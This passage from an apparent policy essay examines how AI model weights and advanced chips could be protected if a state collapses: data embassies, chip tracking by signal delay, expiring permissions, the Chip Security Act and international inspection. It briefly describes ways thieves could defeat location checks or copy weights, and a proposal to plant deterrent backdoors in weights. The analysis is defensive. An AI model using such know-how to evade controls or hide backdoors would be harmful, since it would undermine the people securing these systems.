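If the home state failed, the developer's foreign offices might still have money to pay its staff. Otherwise, an aid organization or another government would have to pay them. After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross paid more than 10,000 staff at about 30 hospitals, and the United Nations flew in cash because the banking system had nearly stopped working. Outsiders can therefore keep essential staff working in a country whose government they don't recognize. But the Taliban controlled the country and let the hospitals operate, and donors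 would have much less sympathy for a company's data center.

Another government would have a stronger motive to pay the administrators, because it might want the model. It could ask for access in return, and the owner might be unable to tell whether that government was protecting the model or recruiting the administrators. The collapse of the United States would also remove the country that paid for most of the help in the 1990s. Allies could agree in advance on a fund and on who would control it, preferably several governments jointly, so that none could use it to take the weights.

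The developer can also limit what its staff could sell. Someone who looks after encrypted disks but cannot obtain the key is less valuable to a gang than someone who can read the weights. This also protects the staff, provided the gang knows they cannot obtain the key.

### Storage abroad under treaty

Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records, such as the population and land registers, in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017. The servers are in a Luxembourg government data center, but Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part without Estonia's permission. If an invader occupied Estonia, its government could continue to use these records from abroad.

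Under a similar arrangement for weights, a copy would survive a collapse at home, and the treaty would forbid the host government to seize it. An encrypted backup of a few terabytes fits on a handful of drives, so it would need little space or power. Running the model for many users from the same site would require accelerators, which would make the site a much more tempting target.

A private company cannot sign a treaty, so its government would have to sign for it. That government would probably want some say over the weights, which the company might resist. If the government then collapsed, perhaps nobody would have clear authority to open the vault or complain about a break-in. The treaty would need to name a successor, such as a group of allied governments, and explain how the host should recognize it.

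Legal protection also depends on a host government willing and able to enforce it. In 1979 Iranian militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran, and the new government supported them instead of removing them. The militants later pieced together documents that the staff had shredded. An encrypted file would be safer than shredded paper, but only if the key was kept somewhere else.

### Tracking and disabling accelerators

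Hendrycks and colleagues propose what they call compute security, which mainly aims to know where every advanced chip is and keep it from rogue actors. Sellers would need a license that identifies the chips and their buyer, and buyers would have to report each resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centers, helped by cameras that reveal tampering, and check that chips declared broken or obsolete had been destroyed. If owners kept a copy of these records abroad, investigators could tell what was missing after a collapse, which they could not do for much of Iraq's arsenal.

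A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 3 milliseconds must have come from within 300 kilometers:

200 km/ms × 3 ms ÷ 2 = 300 km

A thief could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the reply arrive sooner. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, replies to servers in several places narrow the chip's location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers. That is usually enough to identify the country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a thief who extracted the secret key could make another machine answer from the approved location.

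Hendrycks and colleagues would go further and have chips shut down or limit themselves after crossing a forbidden border. Chips might also need regular permission from an authority to keep working, or refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list. The approved list would prevent looters from combining stolen servers into a training cluster, even if each server could still run a model. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could provide several of these functions without a new chip design. They acknowledge that the measures would reduce smuggling but not end it.

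American policy has moved towards tracking chips but not disabling them. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The system uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorized places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 accelerators, fewer than the first stage of Stargate UAE might have. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

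Congress is also close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect when advanced chips sent abroad are diverted. The Senate had put it in its version of the annual defense bill by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders cleared it for the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The defense bill had not yet passed, although Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

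The act would do little about a site that a militia had seized. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the House defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) requires proof that exported chips have not gone illegally to a "destination of concern", mainly countries under an American arms embargo. Chips that stayed in a captured building in an approved country would pass a location check. The amendment does not direct officials to require a kill switch or any other way to disable a chip. It also exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not help if the American state failed.

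Critics disagree about whether the act asks too much or too little. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warned that an earlier version of the act, which asked officials to study kill switches, could make chips easier to attack. A switch that disables chips worldwide would be a valuable target for hackers.

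Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, considers the act too weak. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that its inspections are "periodic" and not explicitly random, so a dishonest owner might have time to hide something. The act also allows but does not require the Commerce Department to record each exported chip's location and user. The department would have up to a year to impose the first requirements, so they might not take effect until the end of 2027.

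The table compares how the proposed measures would work in a collapse.

| Measure | If the site has no network | If no authority can enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Still work if inspectors can travel | Whoever holds the site can refuse entry |
| Statements from the owner | The owner may not know what is there | False statements go unpunished |
| Location checks by signal delay | The chip cannot answer | Somebody may learn where the chip is but be unable to recover it |
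| Remote shutdown | The command does not arrive | Still works if somebody holds the codes |
| Permission that expires | The chip stops after a delay | The chip stops unless somebody can renew its permission |
| Shutdown after tampering | Still works | Still works unless the thief defeats it |

A missing reply is also ambiguous. A war could cut off thousands of chips at once, and the tracker would get no reply from stolen chips or from chips in an intact building with a broken cable. Tracking would become useful again only when a buyer reconnected the stolen chips, perhaps in another country.

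Permission that expires is more promising because the chip stops working unless the permission is renewed. If a site renewed a seven-day permission every day, its chips would work for six to seven days after it lost contact. The expiry would greatly reduce the resale value of looted servers, but a thief could copy the weights before then and run them on other hardware. A shorter permission would give the thief less time but cause more outages for honest users.

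Such a system also needs an authority that survives. If one American company issued all the permissions and the United States collapsed, accelerators in hospitals, laboratories and companies around the world could stop within a week. Backup authorities in several countries would prevent this, but each would add another set of codes that someone could steal. The chips would also need strong protection against tampering, since whoever seized them could work on them undisturbed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the methods it describes still need years of research.

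### Protecting the weights when the guards have gone

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies protect weights with several layers of defense and give access only to people who need it. Restricting access would still help in a collapse, because a captor would find fewer employees who could open the weights. They also want governments to help vet employees, test companies' defenses, and share intelligence about threats and about employees fired as serious security risks. This help would end if the government collapsed.

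One of their less conventional ideas is for a company to announce that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, meaning weaknesses that would expose anyone who used a stolen copy. This would need neither staff nor a network, and it might deter buyers even if it were a bluff. However, a thief who ran the model on an isolated machine would have little to fear, and a real backdoor could endanger the company's own customers if somebody else discovered it.

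Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists. The ban would keep people from downloading models with these dangerous skills, but it would make a stolen closed model more valuable because public models would lack them. Governments adopting it would therefore have more reason to protect closed models against a collapse.

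### International inspection and custody

Belfield would make a new international agency, modeled on the IAEA, responsible for inspections. A separate agreement would allow only countries that met its standards to import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a unique identifier for each chip and a registry, then add records of every transfer and random audits. Belfield argues that chips suit this approach because many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

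*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers physical inspections the most practical starting point. Governments could immediately let inspectors count the chips in a data center and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. If a state began to collapse, its neighbors would then have a reliable list of what to look for.

Inspectors cannot defend a building, though, and the IAEA's seals at Al Qa'qaa did not stop the explosives from disappearing. Belfield's main incentive would also lose its force. A government that hopes to buy more chips has a reason to admit inspectors, but a militia or a regime fighting for survival may not care about future purchases. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and writes that the case for them would weaken if developers could train frontier models on widely scattered hardware or with far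 fewer chips.

An agency with the right to remove weights or chips would be more useful than one that only counts them. A country could consent in advance to the kind of removal that Kazakhstan and Georgia allowed in the 1990s, for example by letting the agency take over a site if the government loses control of the surrounding area. The owner would also have to agree, and would want to know who could read the weights afterwards, and somebody would still have to supply the aircraft and troops.

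### Plans for losing a site

RAND's 2024 report, the draft SL5 standard and the NIST draft contain no procedure for abandoning a site. A developer, cloud company or government may still have its own plan and keep it secret because an attacker could use the details.

A developer could safely publish some parts of its plan. It could disclose that it stores its keys outside the countries where it runs its models, that no local employee can retrieve them, and that a site locks itself after losing contact for a stated time. It could also let an independent auditor watch a drill in which staff shut down a working site, erase its keys and restore the model elsewhere. The drill would show how long this takes, which the developer needs to know to decide how much warning is enough.
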